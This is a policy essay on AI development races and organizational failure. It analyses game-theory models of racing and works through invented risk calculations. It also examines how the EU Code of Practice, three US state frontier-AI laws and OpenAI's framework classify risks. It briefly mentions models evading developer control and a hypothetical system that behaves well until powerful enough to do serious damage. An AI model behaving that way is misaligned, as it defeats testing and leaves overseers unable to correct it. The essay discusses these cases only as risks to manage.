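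People inside the industry have also called for a slower pace. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did so in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and employees did so in the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed. Amodei and the employees know things about the technology that outsiders don't, so their concern deserves some weight. But their concern is a judgement about the risk, and people with similar access disagree, so the facts inside the companies don't settle the question.

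The essay and Anthropic's policy are more compatible than they may seem, because a company can refuse to pause alone when rivals are close and still want everyone to slow down together. But if developers disagree about whether a slowdown is needed, those who want one still face the problem of what happens when only some developers slow down.

### The case for racing

Some people who accept that AI is dangerous still think their own country or company should race. If a careful developer slows down, a careless or hostile one may build the most powerful AI first. On this view, racing could lower the total risk.

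Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, identify four assumptions behind the view that a country should race to build AGI: AGI is feasible soon, it would let its owner dominate the world, a country's security depends on who gets that power, and a rival is racing or probably will. Supporters of racing add that AGI could bring enormous benefits, such as cures for diseases, and that delay postpones them. They also argue that safety researchers need more capable AI systems to study and to use as assistants, so slowing AI down would slow safety research.

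Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the choice as a game between two countries. The table gives one country's payoffs, first as supporters of racing see them and then after Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's first two corrections.

| What happens | Payoff according to supporters of racing | Corrected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| This country races and its rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
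| This country holds back and its rival races | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |

The supporters' version is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both race because they think a race would greatly increase the risk of catastrophe, and they lower the payoff from racing alone because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. A rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the project, and an only slightly better AI system might not be enough for domination.

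The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is correct if a dominant strategy must do better in every case. But in the corrected table, racing does as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. The corrections alone therefore don't defeat the case for racing, because a country with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still choose to race.

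Their most important reply is that one country's choice affects the other's. A country that races makes its rival feel threatened and suggests that mutual restraint is impossible, so the rival becomes more likely to race. Suppose the rival would race with probability 90% if this country races and 50% if it holds back. Using the corrected payoffs, racing is worth

0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2,

and holding back is worth

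0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5.

Holding back is better in this case, but if restraint lowered the rival's probability of racing only to 70%, it would be worth 0.9 and racing would be better. With these payoffs, restraint has to lower the rival's chance of racing by more than a third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers to show only the order of the outcomes, so the one-third threshold isn't an estimate. But the argument still depends on how strongly rivals respond to each other, which nobody has measured for AI.

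They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens, because they consider that scenario unrealistic. They argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, since governments had invested relatively little in frontier AI, researchers were moving between countries and developers were releasing many leading models openly. They also note that extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival. If it is, two countries racing could be the worst outcome, and a country should hold back even when its rival doesn't.

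Their answer to the argument about safety research is stronger. If a race doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Much safety research also consists of tests for danger, which are useful only if someone can stop a system that fails them, and racing makes that harder. More capable systems may still help researchers, but those systems would also arrive without a race, and researchers would then have longer to use them.

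A careful developer could still lower the total risk by speeding up. In an invented example, a careful developer competes with a careless one. If the careful developer goes slowly, each is equally likely to finish first, and the chance of catastrophe is 4% if the careful one wins and 20% if the careless one does. The total risk is 12%. If the careful developer speeds up, it wins 80% of the time, but the chance of catastrophe when it wins rises to 8%. The total risk falls to 10.4%.

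Now suppose the careless developer responds by cutting more corners, which raises its risk to 30%. The total becomes 12.4%, so this small change in the rival's behaviour is enough to make going slowly the better choice for the careful developer.

Even where speeding up helps, the race may still be harmful. If both developers had agreed to go slowly, and this had reduced the careless one's risk to 10%, the total risk would have been 7%. A careful developer can therefore believe that it should race, given that its rival might, and also that the race is a disaster. Whether racing belongs on a list of risk factors depends on how the risk would change if neither developer raced.

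### The sign and the size

The evidence supports the view that the race as a whole raises the risk. A race gives developers a reason to take less care, and Anthropic's policy on pausing takes its competitive position into account. Ending the race by agreement would therefore probably lower the risk from misalignment and accidents. It is less certain that one developer slowing down alone would lower the risk, and this could raise it if a much more careless developer took its place.

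We don't know how much racing raises the risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race accounts for all of the risk or, under favourable conditions, none of it. In Gan's model, the race's share ranges from 24% to 92%. These results don't usefully narrow the range for the real figure, because each depends on assumptions about how much danger extra care would remove.

To estimate how much racing raises the risk, researchers need to know how much a race changes developers' conduct, such as the share of releases that lack proper testing, and how much that conduct changes the chance of a catastrophe. They could measure the first by comparing how long the same company tests its models when a rival is about to release one and when no rival is, but the second is much harder to measure.

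Suppose such a study found that racing doubles the share of inadequately tested releases from 10% to 20%. If an adequately tested release has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and an inadequately tested one has a 3% chance, racing raises the average chance per release from 1.2% to 1.4%, or by about a sixth. If the chances are instead 0.1% and 5%, racing raises the average from 0.59% to 1.08%, or by more than four fifths. Racing has the same effect on testing in both cases, so researchers could not tell which case is real by collecting more data about testing.

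Smaller failures such as the break-ins can help estimate the second quantity only if catastrophes have similar causes. Better testing might prevent most break-ins but miss a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to do serious damage. A study of break-ins would then overestimate how much extra testing time helps, and so how much risk a race adds by shortening that time. The study could also underestimate the added risk, if developers fix small failures quickly whether or not they are racing and need a long period without racing only to find the rare, severe ones.

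## Does the choice change what companies and governments must do?

Regulators and companies also keep lists of AI risks. If a risk is on one of these lists, somebody usually has to test for it, decide how much of it is acceptable and report the result. None of the European and American lists below includes a race between developers. They don't include organizational failure either, but the same documents contain many rules about how developers should run themselves.

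### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose AI models, and a voluntary Code of Practice (2025) describes one way to meet them. The code's safety and security chapter, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, was drafted on the assumption that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

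Companies that sign the Code must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- humans losing control of a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's behaviour or beliefs.

They must also look for other serious risks that could come from the model. For each risk they identify, they write scenarios, test the model, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. They may proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

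The Code has a separate list of 37 possible sources of risk, and it defines a source about as broadly as ISO 31000 does. The entries include abilities such as hacking, tendencies such as seeking power, and circumstances such as poor infrastructure security. The list includes neither competition between developers nor weak internal governance, but it isn't exhaustive, and a company could add either.

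Misalignment is listed as a source, and loss of control is the risk it may cause. Companies still have to test models for harmful tendencies, so calling something a source doesn't necessarily mean they can ignore it.

A race fits badly among the Code's risks because the Code covers risks that stem from a model. For each of the four required risks, a company must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. A level for cyberattacks might be the ability to break into a well-defended network without help. A company can't define such a level for a race, because a developer could build the same model whether it had five close rivals or none.

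If the drafters had made competition a fifth required risk, a company that judged the race unacceptable would have to hold back its model, even though no change to the model would end the race. A careful company might then stop while less careful rivals continued.

Listing competition as a source of risk would be more workable, because the Code requires a safety margin that accounts for changes in those sources. A company might then have to leave more room for error if its rivals' releases pressured it to shorten its tests.

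Competitors' conduct can already relax one duty. A company needn't meet the Code's security commitment for a model if anyone can download a more capable one. This is reasonable, because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model, but it means that one company can release another from this commitment by publishing a more capable model.

### Three states and one company

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on *frontier* models, which they define as models trained with very large amounts of computing power. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), all three laws follow the same core template.

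The text of California's SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

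1. It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The same definition appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315. It leaves out catastrophes that a race could cause without misuse, misalignment or accident. A preventive war fought with ordinary missiles doesn't require a model to do any of the three things the definition lists, and people who gradually lose their income and influence to AI don't lose them in a single incident. All three laws also exclude risks from the federal government's lawful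 activity.

California's lawmakers mention competition in their findings, but as something that greater transparency can advance. They come closer to treating organizational failure as a risk factor when they express concern that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks "unless" developers build it with "careful diligence and reasonable precaution".

Each law requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company sets capability thresholds, responds to incidents and governs itself internally. The laws leave most of the details of internal governance to the company.

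In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three areas of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. One criterion for including a risk is that OpenAI can measure it, which would be difficult for a race. The framework instead treats competition as a reason OpenAI might adjust its safeguards, and internal governance as a procedure in which an advisory group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations to management.

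### Who owns a race?

Under the EU Code, companies assign "ownership" of risks to executives, such as the head of research. That person can order more tests for dangerous capabilities or delay a release. No executive could own the risk of a race in this sense, because ending a race requires rivals to change their behaviour too.

A company can still control how it responds to a race. In Gan's model of three companies, a company that slows down alone reduces risk only about a quarter as much as a common rule for all three would. Under the model's assumptions, the rest of the reduction depends on an agreement or a regulator. If the companies tried to make such an agreement privately, they might break competition law.

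Listing a race as a risk at least directs attention to governments, which can bind several companies at once or negotiate with other states. If a race is treated only as a factor, it can easily become nobody's responsibility, as New York's law shows. The law preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a catastrophe. A developer could try to blame competitive pressure, although a court might not accept this, and the law makes nobody responsible for reducing that pressure.

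Some public bodies could do part of the job. From 2028, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services must publish a yearly report that includes any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. It could use this report to track competition, but it doesn't have to. The office can also make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), but as a state body it can't negotiate a treaty with China.

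The EU's AI Office may know more about the race than any company in it. Companies that sign the Code must estimate when they will have a model that passes their next risk level, and give the AI Office their full frameworks. If three companies expected to pass the same level within a month of one another, the AI Office could see this even if none of the companies could.

A regulator could also measure the effects of a race directly, for example by collecting the number of days each company spends testing a model before release. If the average fell from 60 days to 30 in a year, the regulator could set a minimum for all companies. A regulator who sees the whole industry could set a threshold for a race in this way, which an evaluator who sees only one model can't do. Banking regulators handle lending booms similarly. No bank can stop a boom alone, so regulators watch total lending and can require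 all banks to hold more capital when lending grows too fast.

### Rules for badly run companies

Organizational failure has a clearer owner, because each company can change its own management. The table compares what the four instruments require.

| Instrument | Board oversight | Independent audit | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | A board committee or another independent body is an accepted way to comply | External assurance where appropriate | Not retaliating is one example of a healthy risk culture |
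| California | Not specified | Not required | Legal protection, plus an anonymous internal channel at large developers |
| New York | Not specified | Not required | No section on them |
| Illinois | Not specified | Required every year from 2028 | Legal protection and an internal reporting process |

The EU Code has the most detailed rules about management. Under the accepted way to comply, an executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. This separation would make it harder for one person to cut a test to meet their own deadline. Companies must also give the people responsible for risk enough staff, money and computing power. The Code suggests signs of a healthy culture, such as staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns.

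Illinois has an audit requirement that Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as having "no analog" in California or New York law. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and must examine the developer's internal controls as well as whether it followed the rules. This includes checking whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report.

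Such an audit might have caught some of the lapses before the Hugging Face break-in. An auditor can find a gap like the one in OpenAI's monitoring by comparing a company's written controls with its practice, but would find it harder to judge whether staff should have recognized one alert as a serious warning.

California protects safety staff who report their employer if they reasonably believe that it has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Suppose managers cut testing from ten days to five to beat a rival. If the company promised ten days in its framework, an employee can report a breach. If it promised only "adequate testing", the employee may have to show reason to believe that the cut creates a catastrophic danger.

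A developer can also weaken its framework openly. All three states require it to publish and justify a major change within 30 days, but the developer could cite competitive pressure as its justification. The penalties are small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so reaching the market a few days earlier could be worth more than the fine. Bad publicity might be a stronger deterrent.

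### Does classification drive priorities?

In these instruments, listing a risk creates work. A company that signs the EU Code, for example, has to assess harmful manipulation even if it wouldn't have chosen to. But regulators write these lists into rules, so this doesn't show that a researcher's decision to call a race a risk or a risk factor has any such effect.

Some evidence suggests that expert advice can influence legislation. California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and then set up an expert working group. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as an attempt to implement that group's recommendations, and as much narrower than the earlier bill. This doesn't establish whether the group's way of classifying risks affected SB 53.

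Legal definitions can also spread from state to state. New York amended its act to follow California's more closely, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains, and Illinois then used the same definition of catastrophic risk. If California had included harms from competition, the other two states might have copied that too. But California's lawmakers might have left competition out anyway, because a legal duty needs a person or company to carry it out.

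Organizational failure is the best counterexample to the claim that classification drives priorities. The EU Code lists it neither as a risk nor as a source of risk, yet one of the Code's ten commitments is about responsibility, resources and risk culture. The Code counts these measures as *mitigations*, or ways of reducing the listed risks. Its drafters probably gave organizational failure this much attention because they knew what companies could do about it.

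The claim that the choice affects spending and research rests mostly on argument. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that dividing risks into misuse and accidents directs attention away from structural causes. This is plausible, and the experiments with fault trees show that a list can change people's estimates of probability, but they don't show that it changes budgets. What a company can do may also influence how it classifies risks. Shah and colleagues grouped risks by the remedies needed, and left structural risks out of their company's plan because a developer could do little about them alone.

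Researchers could test this directly by giving grant-makers the same evidence and the same imaginary budget, but showing half of them a list with a category for races and the other half a list without one. If the first group gave substantially more money to work on races, the category would have changed their priorities. The experiment would need a follow-up with real money, since people may divide an imaginary budget more evenly than a real one.

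### One factor, several catastrophes

A person who leaves races off the list of catastrophes can still think they deserve more attention than anything on it, because a race may raise several of the listed risks at once. Whether races deserve more attention depends on how much can be achieved by working on them compared with working on the listed risks. In the earlier invented example, a race has an 80% chance of happening and the total risk of catastrophe is 7.85%. The table shows how much some modest improvements would reduce that total.

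| Improvement | Fall in total risk |
|---|---|
| The chance of a race falls from 80% to 70% | 0.49 percentage points |
| Misalignment becomes a tenth less likely, with or without a race | 0.50 percentage points |
| Misuse becomes a tenth less likely, with or without a race | 0.26 percentage points |

Lowering the chance of a race by ten points is worth almost twice as much as cutting misuse by a tenth, and about as much as cutting misalignment by a tenth, but it may be much harder. A treaty campaign with a 5% chance of ending the race would lower the chance of a race only from 80% to 76%. That is worth 0.19 points, less than either of the other two cuts. These figures would be the same whether or not the race was on the main list.

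The lack of an owner could still affect the comparison. If companies already spend heavily on testing models for dangerous capabilities but few people work on agreements between rivals, the next million dollars might achieve more if spent on agreements. But people may be avoiding that work because they have concluded that agreements are unlikely to succeed. A funder would need to find out whether this is the reason before treating the neglect as an opportunity.
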